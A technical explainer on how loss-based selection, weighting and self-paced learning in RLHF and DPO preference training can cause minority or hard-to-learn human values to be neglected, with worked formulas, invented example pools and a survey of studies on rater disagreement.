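# When a learner's own losses decide which human preferences it studies: which values are neglected, and what prevents it

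## How models learn from human preferences, and where the learner can choose

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgements of their output. People compare a model's responses, a formula turns their choices into numbers, and training uses those numbers to make the preferred kind of response more likely. Developers use RLHF because nobody can write down a formula for a tactful answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers.

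Those judgements are expensive, and some improve a model far more than others, so many systems select them by a rule instead of at random. The rule uses the model's current predictions to decide which comparisons people should label, which ones to keep, or how heavily each one counts. This is loss-based selection, where the loss is a number that measures how badly the model currently predicts a recorded preference. Engineers write the rule, but its results depend on the model's own errors, so a model that predicts some people's preferences poorly may end up with less evidence about those people, or with more. A value is neglected if the model learns it worse than it would have from the same number of randomly chosen comparisons. Random selection is only a baseline, and it can serve minorities badly too, since a view that one person in fifty holds will appear in roughly one comparison in fifty.

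### What a comparison records

A preference comparison consists of a prompt, two responses, and a record of which response a person preferred. Raters often answer on a graded scale of five or eight steps, and developers commonly reduce the answer to a single bit before training. Lambert stresses in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response need not be good. The rater only preferred it to the other response shown, and both may be wrong.

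Two ordinary practices shape the data before any selection rule is applied. Lambert notes that professional workforces, not a sample of users, produce the data for the most popular models. Because models differ in how they write, developers also want comparisons between responses from the model in training or a closely related one, so nobody compares responses that such a model doesn't produce.

The running example is an invented case in which a user asks how to tell her mother that she won't be home for the holiday. Response A advises telling her plainly and soon, while Response B advises first speaking to an aunt, who can prepare the mother for the news. A rater chooses between them based partly on a view about candour and family, but the record contains only the letter of the chosen response.

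### From choices to a loss

The standard way to turn such records into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a reward, r, and lets the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 becomes 0.50, 1 becomes 0.73, and 3 becomes 0.95. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change the probability. The formula has no term for who is answering, so all raters share one r and their disagreements appear as randomness.

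A reward model is a neural network that estimates r. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual construction, a language model with an extra final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the average of

loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(other))

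Suppose the reward model gives response A a reward of 1.5 and response B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.73. If the rater picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picks B, which the model gave a probability of 0.27, the loss is 1.31. A prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 whichever response the rater picks. When a confident prediction is wrong, the loss grows roughly linearly with the difference in rewards, with no upper limit.

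In classic RLHF the finished reward model then scores new responses, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Write π(y) for the probability that the language model gives to response y, π₀(y) for the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β for the strength of the penalty. For any reward r, the language model that best trades reward against drift satisfies

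π(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Both responses answer the same prompt and so share the same Z, which cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

DPO loss = −log σ(β log(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β log(π(other)/π₀(other)))

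The language model's own probabilities now take the place of the reward. When training starts from the reference copy, the two responses in each comparison have equal implied rewards, so every comparison has a loss of 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made response A twenty times as likely as it was originally and response B half as likely. The implied rewards are then 0.30 and −0.07, the predicted probability that the rater prefers A is 0.59, and the loss is 0.53 if the rater did prefer A.

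### Why a weight of zero teaches nothing

Training moves in small steps. Each step uses the gradient, which lists how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters, and shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. For n comparisons with losses ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the gradient of the average is a weighted sum:

gradient of the average = (1/n) · gradient of ℓ₁ + … + (1/n) · gradient of ℓₙ

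Each comparison's gradient is multiplied by a weight, which in plain averaging is 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. A selection rule replaces these equal weights with others. A comparison with zero weight has no effect on that training step, just as if it had been deleted or never sent for labelling. The model may still get better at predicting it, because similar comparisons affect the same parameters. How much that helps depends on whether any similar comparisons are left.

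Even when all recorded choices have equal weight, some push the model harder than others. For the Bradley-Terry loss, a push has strength 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the recorded choice. A choice predicted at 0.05 therefore pushes nineteen times as hard as one predicted at 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues highlight this factor in DPO, where removing it could make the language model degenerate. *Pre-DPO* (2025) points out that the factor starts near 0.5 for every pair when the model and its reference copy begin identical, and that its values spread out during training.

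So plain training on random comparisons already gives more weight to those the model gets wrong. Loss-based selection is different because it changes the training target. In plain training, the target is still the average loss over all the comparisons, and the factor 1 − p comes from differentiating that loss.

### Four points of choice

The model's current state can affect preference learning when the model generates responses, when people label comparisons between them, when developers filter the labelled comparisons, and when the training formula weights them.

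Most of the money in preference learning goes to labelling. In the usual active learning loop, described in *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), a scoring rule uses the current model to rank a pool of unlabelled pairs, people label the top-ranked pairs, the model retrains, and the cycle repeats. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write sixteen responses to each prompt, then requested a judgement on the pair for which the predictions of a hundred small add-on networks differed most. With fewer than 20,000 judgements, they matched conventional training on 200,000, although the judgements came from a larger reward model rather than people.

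In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a large recent example of filtering, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) cut a dataset from 40 million preference pairs to 26 million. In the automatic stage, one rule kept a pair without further checks if their best reward model gave the recorded preference a probability above one half. If the reward model disagreed with the recorded preference, other language models judged the pair again.

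Weighting is less drastic than removing comparisons, since all of them can stay in the dataset. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each comparison's DPO loss by p^γ, which shrinks the loss of pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. With γ set to 0.05, as in the paper, its gradient formula gives a pair that the model ranks wrongly by a reward difference of 3 a gradient of size 0.69, compared with 0.95 under DPO. For a pair ranked wrongly by 10, the gradient is 0.30 instead of 1.00. The further the model is from a recorded preference, the more the weighting reduces the correction. Weights can also depend on something other than the loss. Weighted preference optimization, which *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes, gives more influence to pairs that are more compatible with the current model's own output.

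Each response a model generates for training uses up computing budget. For prompts with checkable answers, *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026) describes a rule that cuts a prompt's allowance from eight responses to two if all its earlier responses were correct, and reallocates the rest to other prompts. *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on such tasks usually discards prompts whose responses were all correct, or gives them no weight.

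A single system can choose at more than one point. In *ACTIVEDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025), the language model being trained writes new responses every round, and a measure computed from its gradients then picks the pairs that people label. If the model has stopped writing a certain kind of response, people can't label it, however good the selection rule is.

### Easiest, least certain, hardest

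Selection rules also differ in which comparisons they favour. Easiest-first rules favour comparisons with a low loss. The classic example is self-paced learning, which adds harder examples as training goes on. Least-certain-first rules, usually called uncertainty sampling, favour comparisons whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. Hardest-first rules favour comparisons with a high loss.

The hardest comparison for a model can differ from the one it is least certain about, because a model can be confident and wrong. "Confident" here means only that the probability is near 0 or 1. In the holiday question, suppose further training on other raters, most of whom liked frank advice, has widened the reward difference to 3 in favour of response A, and the next rater picks B. Suppose there are two other comparisons, one between two wedding toasts, where the model has no preference, and one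 between two fixes for a software bug, where the model strongly favours one fix and the rater agrees. The model is least certain about the toasts, but the holiday question is the hardest of the three.

| Comparison | Predicted probability of A | Rater preferred | Loss | Direction that favours it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 0.95 | A | 0.05 | Easiest first |
| Wedding toast | 0.50 | A | 0.69 | Least certain first |
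| Holiday question | 0.95 | B | 3.05 | Hardest first |

Before anyone answers, the bug fix and the holiday question look identical. Both stand at 0.95, and uncertainty sampling passes over both. The loss exists only once a rater has chosen, so a hardest-first rule at the labelling stage has to work from an estimate. An obvious estimate is the average of the two possible losses, weighted by the model's own probabilities:

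expected loss = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This quantity is the entropy of the prediction, and Shen and colleagues give it as the scoring rule for uncertainty sampling. It is 0.69 for the toast and 0.19 for the holiday question, whose actual loss is 3.05. The estimate for the holiday question is sixteen times too low because it is calculated from the prediction, which is wrong. Asghari and colleagues instead measured disagreement among many networks. That measure is zero for the toast if all hundred networks put it at 0.50, and it singles out the holiday question only if some of the networks favor the other answer.

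Liu and colleagues, who developed Skywork, found a partial way round this. Early in their pipeline, they tested the reward model on comparisons that people had already checked, then searched the unchecked pool for pairs resembling the ones it got wrong. A misranked pair retrieved up to eight neighbours, while a pair predicted correctly with 0.95 confidence would retrieve one. This stage therefore puts the hardest pairs first, although a later stage of the same pipeline favours pairs the reward model already agrees with. The search can only find mistakes similar to ones that human checking has already exposed.

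The effect of favouring easy pairs depends on whether the selection happens before or after a rater answers. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built two labelling rules that seek out pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, reasoning that such pairs make good training signals. By the model's own estimate, these pairs are easy, and the holiday question is one of them. Such a rule could send that question to a rater, whose answer would expose the model's error. An easiest-first filter applied after the rater has answered would discard that answer.

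## Which values are hard to learn, and the argument that they get neglected

Discarding one answer to the holiday question does little damage by itself. The worry is about what happens over many rounds, when the model that never learned from that answer also affects what it studies next. The argument that hard-to-learn values get neglected has four premises:

1. A comparison's current loss sets how much emphasis it gets, and a higher loss means less emphasis.
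2. Comparisons that express certain values have a persistently higher loss than the rest.
3. Low emphasis keeps their loss high.
4. Nothing outside this loop restores them.

If all four premises are true of a system, it will neglect those values. But each one depends on how the system works, and each is false of some systems.

Hardest-first rules instead give more emphasis to pairs with higher loss. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) describes a rule that keeps only the pairs whose two responses have the closest implicit DPO rewards. A value whose pairs the model can barely rank then gets more attention than it would under random selection.

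A high loss early in training matters little if it soon falls, so the argument holds only if the same comparisons remain poorly learned for a long time. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) provides some support for this, reporting that models learn preference data in a consistent order.

Whether low emphasis keeps a loss high depends on what else the model is learning. Suppose each round of training at full emphasis removes a tenth of the remaining loss, and lower emphasis removes proportionately less. Over twenty rounds, a loss of 1.2 falls to 0.15 at full emphasis, but only to 0.80 at a fifth of full emphasis. If the model learns as much about the value from related comparisons as it would at half emphasis, the loss falls to 0.43 even when the value's own comparisons get no emphasis. The premise that low emphasis keeps a loss high also fails if the loss would stay high at any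 emphasis.

A simple outside correction is to use a schedule that eventually admits every comparison, or to reserve a fixed share of labels for random comparisons. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a more targeted method. A reward model trained on general preferences scores comparisons from a minority group, and the group's own reward model then trains only on those where the general model's ranking differs from the group's choice. This keeps between a third and a half of the data. An easiest-first filter run by the general model would have discarded these same comparisons. The method requires knowing which comparisons came from the minority, which many preference datasets don't record.

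### Five causes of a high loss

The second premise treats hard-to-learn values as one kind of thing, but a comparison can have a high loss for at least five reasons.

Some values are hard to learn because they are rare, so a model has few or no examples to learn from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user struggling with a personal loss, who might want a reply that draws on their faith or a secular one. The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and gave the same everyday prompts to 21 language models, whose English replies matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four candidate replies in the usual way, the set included one expressing traditional values about 15% of the time. Asking for four replies that "represent diverse values" raised that to 60%. If no candidate expresses a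 value, that value never produces a training loss that a selection rule could use.

Other values, such as respect for an informed refusal, depend on context. When a patient who understands the risks of skipping a treatment tells an assistant she has decided against it, raters prefer the reply that accepts her decision and helps with what comes next. If she had misunderstood the risks, they would prefer the reply that explains them. The two conversations may differ by a single sentence, and a model that has only learned to urge treatment will get the informed patient's case wrong. The model can improve if the conversation includes that sentence, but if the rater relied on something the record leaves out, more records of the same kind won't help.

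A distinction may also be beyond the model's capacity. Fairness to an opponent, for instance, can depend on whether a summary of their argument is accurate or subtly slanted, and a small model may be unable to detect the slant. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* argues that difficulty is relative to capacity, and that larger models can benefit from examples that make smaller ones worse.

Raters can also disagree because their values differ. Those who value candour and those who value family harmony can read the holiday question with equal care and choose differently. A model with one reward for everyone can't predict both groups' choices with confidence.

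Finally, the record may be wrong. A rater who cares about privacy prefers the reply that withholds a neighbour's address, but clicks the wrong button. A model that has learned about privacy will have a high loss on that record because it predicts what the rater meant.

### The same loss from different causes

Suppose a share q of raters prefers response A, and the model gives that choice a probability p. Averaged over the raters,

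average loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The average loss is lowest when p equals q, and that minimum is zero only if everyone agrees. If raters are evenly split, it can't fall below 0.69. This minimum is the irreducible part of the loss, often called aleatoric uncertainty. Better learning can remove the rest, which is the epistemic part.

Three comparisons with the same average loss of 1.20 show how little that number reveals:

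- All raters prefer A, and the model gives A a probability of 0.30. Training can remove the entire loss.
- Raters are evenly split, and the model gives A a probability of 0.90. Training can remove at most 0.51, by bringing the prediction down to 0.50.
- All raters prefer A and the model gives it 0.70, but the record wrongly lists B. The loss on this record grows as the model improves, reaching 4.6 when the model gives A a probability of 0.99.

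A rule that gives less weight to high losses treats these comparisons the same way. It does the most harm when raters agree and some harm when they are split, but it helps when a comparison was misrecorded.

Whether uncertainty counts as reducible or irreducible depends partly on convention. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses the common assumption for reward models that people's choices are random but the underlying rewards aren't. All uncertainty about the rewards is then epistemic, or reducible, while a lasting moral disagreement counts as noise in the choices, like an accidental click. According to *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), some researchers call uncertainty from a model's limited capacity irreducible because no amount of data would remove it, while others call it reducible because a better-suited model would.

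Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that in some cases no amount of further data from the same source reduces even epistemic uncertainty, although a different kind of observation would. The refusal whose deciding fact was never recorded looks like such a case, because more records like it wouldn't supply the fact, but a change to the labelling form might. Young also shows that disagreement among separately trained networks can fall to zero while uncertainty remains, so selection rules based on such disagreement, like the one Asghari and colleagues used, could miss that uncertainty.

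In *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples*, Forouzesh and Thiran (2023) assigned each of 200 image classes one of five levels of difficulty and one of five levels of label error. They varied difficulty in three ways: by how many examples a class had, how varied those examples were, and how close they were to the boundary with another class. Loss rose with difficulty in all three versions, and also with label error. A filter that removes high-loss examples to get rid of wrong labels can therefore also remove difficult examples with correct labels.

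Forouzesh and Thiran did find a measure that grew with label error but not with difficulty. It is the distance, midway through training, between the network's internal representation of an image and the average representation for its labelled class. The measure works because correctly labelled images of one class come to resemble each other inside the network. Preference comparisons also raise the problem of telling label error from difficulty, but they have no obvious equivalent of a class, so the measure may not transfer to them.

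In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) tested 13 methods of scoring difficulty in more than 14,000 set-ups, mostly on images. The methods generally got worse at finding hard examples as those examples made up more of the data. They also stress that such scores can't show which type of hardness a dataset contains.

### How often people disagree

Several studies have tried to measure how much disagreement preference data contain. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgements behind two datasets that had been released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, excluding pairs on which everyone had at most a slight preference. By that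 measure, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. The original HelpSteer2 release had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so a model trained on it could not calculate a loss on those pairs.

Most of this disagreement wasn't about moral values. The researchers read samples of the diverging pairs and found that length was a cause in 38% of cases in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, and that about a fifth involved an ambiguous request. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% and 24% of cases, respectively. Only about 5% concerned whether to comply or refuse, although another 20% in MultiPref concerned how to refuse. A pair could have several causes, so these figures overlap.

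The team then tested whether reward models could identify the pairs that divided people, treating a small reward gap as a sign of disagreement. The score was the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair ranked as more divisive than a randomly chosen agreed pair, so guessing scores 0.50. Standard models trained on majority labels scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2, and training on every annotator's label didn't help. Models that predicted a spread of rewards scored 0.62 and 0.65. A standard reward model can therefore give a diverging pair as large a reward gap as an agreed one, and a record of the less common choice then gets a high loss.

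People also disagree when they respond to the same prompt about values. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 21 language models and 1,500 people born in 75 countries, whom the researchers encouraged to raise values and controversies. Different topics could explain some of the variation in their ratings, so the researchers also looked at groups of people who had asked the same thing, such as seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within these groups.

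The same person can also give conflicting answers, so disagreement between ratings may not reflect a clash of values. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for cases where one person had rated the same or nearly the same exchange more than once. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The researchers then examined 44 of the inconsistencies in which the exchange was identical, and judged that in 25 the person had no real preference to report. One participant had rated a plain greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In another 14 cases people seemed to have formed a view on the spot, four looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one reflected a real but unsettled opinion.

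Removing inconsistent annotators to reduce noise can change which view of harm the data supports. Ghafouri and colleagues tried this on *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of harm ratings for prompts chosen because people were likely to disagree about them. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

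Small panels make it even harder to separate values from noise. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three people assessing three responses to each prompt. On 79% of prompts, a majority approved at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most of the panel accepted. But participants approved 65% of the responses they judged. If each verdict had been independent and random, with a 65% chance of approval, about 80% of prompts would have produced the same result. The 79% figure therefore can't show that the discarded answers reflected coherent viewpoints, and participants' written reasons are better evidence for that. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) raises a similar problem with hate-speech labels from three annotators, where a 2–1 split could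 mean that people drew the line differently or that one of them misread the post.

A group that researchers call a minority may not share a value. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, assigned an emotional-support conversation to the minority if the user gave high scores no more than 60% of the time. 18.6% of conversations met this test, but it would also pick out people who had simply received poor support.

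### Neglect by averaging

Some views are neglected even when a model trains on every comparison with equal weight. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) derives what a model learns from standard training when the data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who they are. The paper calls this missing information hidden context. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, a reward function that can take any form, and a small penalty on large rewards.

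Under those conditions, the learned rewards rank responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly chosen response, with a response counting as half preferred to itself. The reason is short. When training has finished, no small change to a response's reward can lower the total loss. For each response a, that gives the equation

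sum over b of P(a preferred to b) = sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) + c · r(a)

where b runs over all the responses and c is a positive constant that comes from the penalty. The left side is a's Borda count multiplied by the number of responses. The right side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward.

With two responses, the Borda count follows the majority, however much the minority cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students in the United States. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 10 units. Including it has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the learned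 reward for including it is about 1.39 lower than for leaving it out. More data from the same users would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't reverse it.

With three responses, pooling can work against the majority's favourite. Add a third reply to the holiday question, which advises writing the mother a letter. Suppose 60% of raters rank the plain answer first, the aunt second and the letter last, while 40% rank the aunt first, the letter second and the plain answer last. The Borda counts are

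- plain answer: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57
- aunt: (0.4 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 3 = 0.63
- letter: (0.4 + 0.0 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.30

The aunt gets the highest reward because every rater prefers her to the letter, even though 60% of raters prefer the plain answer to either alternative. Suppose a selection rule drops the comparison between the aunt and the letter because everyone agrees on it. In the remaining data, the plain answer beats both alternatives by 60 to 40, so it gets the highest reward. The raters' opinions haven't changed, but the choice of pairs has reversed the result. A comparison that seems uninformative can therefore still affect how the model resolves a disagreement elsewhere.

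Pooling doesn't always distort the learned ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context affects every response in the same random way. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly someone feels. Average benefit also isn't obviously the right goal, since it can give a few people with extreme preferences a lot of influence.

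Averages can also hide bad outcomes for some groups. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups of participants choose a language model for everyone. When 100 white participants from the United States chose, the average outcome for the whole population looked better than when a representative group of 100 chose, but non-white participants were worse off. In the US sample, even the most popular model would have been a participant's top choice at most 45% of the time.

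Hidden context has a detectable effect on preference data. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models that predict a range of possible rewards for each response, then measured how much of the variation the visible text explained. For one version of the model, the share was 0.89 on comparisons about helpfulness, 0.77 on comparisons about harmlessness, and 0.53 when the two sets were mixed without marking which comparisons came from which set. A low share suggests that the data are missing something but doesn't identify what is missing.

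Neglect by averaging and neglect by selection need different remedies. The Pell Grant result would also occur under random selection, so by the definition used here loss-based selection doesn't count as its cause. Changing the objective might help, for example by minimising the loss of the worst-served group, as worst-group training does. Restoring random selection would remove only any extra harm the selection rule had caused.

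### The example pool

We can compare selection rules on the same invented pool of 1,000 comparisons. In 800 of them, raters prefer the friendlier of two replies, and the model has mostly learned this. Another 150 concern informed refusal. Raters who read the whole conversation agree about these, so nearly all of the model's loss on them is reducible. The last 50 are about friendly tone, but the raters' choices were recorded incorrectly, and the model predicts what the raters meant to choose.

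| Comparisons | Number | Loss of each | Probability given to recorded choice | Share of total loss | Share of total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly tone | 800 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 34% | 49% |
| Informed refusal | 150 | 1.2 | 0.30 | 39% | 35% |
| Misrecorded | 50 | 2.5 | 0.08 | 27% | 16% |

The mean loss is (800 × 0.2 + 150 × 1.2 + 50 × 2.5) / 1,000 = 0.465. The last column sums the strength of each comparison's push on the model, 1 − p, regardless of direction. Informed refusal makes up 15% of the pool but supplies 35% of the push in plain training. The misrecorded comparisons also supply a larger share of the push than of the pool, and they push the model in the wrong direction.

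The pool is tidier than real data. Every comparison in a group has the same loss, and the misrecorded comparisons have a higher loss than all the others, so any cut-off between 1.2 and 2.5 would remove them and keep the comparisons about informed refusal. In a real pool, the losses of these two groups would overlap, and nobody would have labelled the groups. The baseline for judging neglect is a random sample of 100 comparisons, which would contain on average 15 about informed refusal and 5 that are misrecorded.

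## Self-paced learning: what easiest-first training optimises

A self-paced learner would start with the example pool's 800 comparisons about friendly tone, because the model already predicts those best. Kumar, Packer and Koller (2010) introduced the method in *Self-Paced Learning for Latent Variable Models* and intended the hard examples to come in later. They wanted to avoid bad local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves even though much better ones exist elsewhere. Curriculum learning, which presents easy examples before hard ones, looked like a remedy, but someone had to decide which examples were easy. Kumar and colleagues instead used the model's current losses to identify the easy examples.

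Write w for the model's parameters, ℓᵢ(w) for the loss of example i, vᵢ for its weight, and λ for the threshold. Leaving out the usual penalty on large parameters, the method looks for the w and the weights that minimise

sum over i of (vᵢ · ℓᵢ(w) − λ · vᵢ), with every vᵢ between 0 and 1

Including an example adds its loss to the total and subtracts λ, so it pays to include an example only if its loss is below λ. Training alternates between two steps:

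1. Hold the model fixed and choose the weights. Every example with a loss below λ gets a weight of 1, and the others get 0.
2. Hold the weights fixed and train the model on the examples that have a weight of 1.

Then λ increases and the steps repeat. In the original experiments, the first round included more than half of the examples, and λ grew by a factor of 1.3 each round until all were included. On one language task, self-paced training reached a significantly better solution than the standard algorithm in 11 of 40 runs and a worse one in one. On a DNA task the gains were mostly small, but for one protein the standard algorithm got stuck, and self-paced training reduced the test error from 35.4% to 30.8%.

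Suppose λ starts at 1.0 for the example pool and the losses stay fixed. The thresholds are then 1.0, 1.3, 1.69, 2.20 and 2.86. Friendly tone enters in the first round, informed refusal in the second, and the misrecorded comparisons in the fifth. Real losses would change between rounds, but the example shows that which comparisons the learner trains on depends heavily on when λ stops rising.

### The hidden objective

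Later versions of the method replace −λv with other functions of the weight. In *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015) write the general objective as

sum over i of (vᵢ · ℓᵢ(w) + f(vᵢ, λ))

The function f must be convex in v, and it must produce weights that fall from 1 towards 0 as the loss rises and that grow with λ. Two common choices are

- the hard rule, f = −λv, which gives v = 1 if ℓ < λ and v = 0 otherwise
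- the linear rule, f = λ(v²/2 − v), which gives v = 1 − ℓ/λ if ℓ < λ and v = 0 otherwise

The linear weight comes from setting the derivative with respect to v, which is ℓ + λ(v − 1), to zero.

Meng and colleagues asked what this alternation minimises while λ stays fixed. Their derivation takes five steps.

1. Let v(ℓ) be the weight that a rule gives to a loss of ℓ, and let F(ℓ) be the area under that weight curve from 0 to ℓ. The slope of F at any loss is then the weight at that loss.
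2. Weights fall as losses rise, so F gets flatter as it goes. A curve like that never rises above its tangent lines, so F(ℓ) ≤ F(ℓ₀) + v(ℓ₀) · (ℓ − ℓ₀) for any starting loss ℓ₀.
3. Take ℓ₀ to be each example's current loss and add up these inequalities. The right-hand side is an upper bound on the total of F, and it equals that total at the current model.
4. The only part of the bound that changes with the model is the sum of v(ℓ₀) · ℓ, which is the weighted loss that the training step minimises.
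5. Training therefore lowers the bound or leaves it alone. The total of F can't exceed the bound, so it can't go up either.

Statisticians call this pattern majorization-minimization. Self-paced learning at a fixed threshold is an instance of it, and the total of F is its hidden objective. For the hard rule,

F(ℓ) = min(ℓ, λ)

In *Understanding Self-Paced Learning under Concave Conjugacy Theory*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2018) derive the hidden objective from the formula instead of the algorithm. For the hard rule, with the best choice of v, vℓ − λv equals ℓ − λ when the loss ℓ is below the threshold λ and 0 when it is above. Both cases can be written as min(ℓ, λ) − λ.

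The hard rule thus caps each loss at λ. An example with a loss above λ adds λ to the total however badly the model predicts it, so its gradient is zero. The linear rule levels off more gradually. Its F is ℓ − ℓ²/(2λ) for losses up to λ and λ/2 above that, where the gradient is again zero.

*On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* (Ma, Liu and Meng, 2017) proves that any model the procedure settles on is a critical point of the hidden objective, meaning a point where its slope is zero. The proof requires weights that change continuously with the loss, so it covers the linear rule but not the hard one. It also requires each training step to come close to the exact minimum of the weighted loss, with errors that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. A few gradient steps on a language model are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

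### What the cap does to the example pool

The last column of this table gives informed refusal's share of the total push on the model, calculated as before but with each comparison's push multiplied by its weight.

| Rule | Weight of friendly tone (loss 0.2) | Weight of informed refusal (loss 1.2) | Weight of misrecorded (loss 2.5) | Refusal's share of push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 35% |
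| Hard, λ = 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Hard, λ = 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 42% |
| Linear, λ = 1.5 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0 | 14% |

At a threshold of 1.0, the model learns nothing from the comparisons about informed refusal. At 1.5, it learns more from them under the hard rule than under random selection, because the hard rule excludes only the errors. The linear rule at the same threshold keeps the informed-refusal comparisons but cuts their share of the influence on the model's updates by more than half. If these comparisons also had a loss of 2.5, as the errors do, no threshold could include them and exclude the errors.

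Mislabelled comparisons can also have a low loss. The model gives the recorded choice in a refusal comparison a probability of 0.30, so if a rater had clicked the wrong button on one of these, the loss would be −log 0.70, or 0.36. A threshold of 1.0 would admit that false record and exclude the 150 true ones. *UASPL* (2026) calls such examples "pseudo-easy" and tries to delay them by adding the network's estimate of its uncertainty to the selection rule, but this can't help where the network is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low.

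The cap can also keep training stuck at a worse model. At λ = 1.0 the hidden objective averages (800 × 0.2 + 150 × 1.0 + 50 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 0.36. Another setting of the parameters might lower the refusal loss to 0.4 and raise the friendly-tone loss slightly, to 0.25. Its hidden objective would be 0.31, which is better even with the cap. But training does not move towards it, because the refusals have no weight at the current model. Kumar and colleagues noted that easiness is a property of a set of examples, and that a set is easy if some model fits all of it. By that standard the 950 correctly recorded comparisons are an easy set, but the alternating steps only test them against the current model. *GAGA* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure's stopping points as partial optima, where changing only the weights or only the model brings no improvement.

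### Whether the neglect lasts

If λ keeps rising, it eventually exceeds every loss, so min(ℓ, λ) becomes ℓ and the hidden objective becomes the ordinary one. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee depends on this, since their last round runs the standard algorithm on all the data. The original definition of a curriculum, as set out in *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (Wang, Chen and Zhu, 2020), similarly requires that no example's weight fall over time and that training end on the full target distribution. Many later methods dropped those conditions.

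*Self-Paced Learning: an Implicit Regularization Perspective* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2016) compared fixed and rising thresholds on a synthetic matrix-completion problem, using a smoother rule. A low fixed threshold discarded some hard but valid examples as outliers. The rising threshold included them gradually and did better than every fixed value tested.

So an easiest-first order doesn't by itself produce permanent neglect. Something also has to keep the hard examples from having their full effect, and the most common candidate is early stopping. Developers often stop raising λ on purpose, because going further would admit noise. Qu and colleagues point out that stopping too soon leaves the model underfitted, that there is surprisingly little theory about where to stop, and that most people find the point by trial and error. If they judge each trial by average accuracy, a human value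 that makes up a small part of the test data has little influence on where they stop. Selective DPO makes the limit permanent by excluding the hardest preference pairs altogether.

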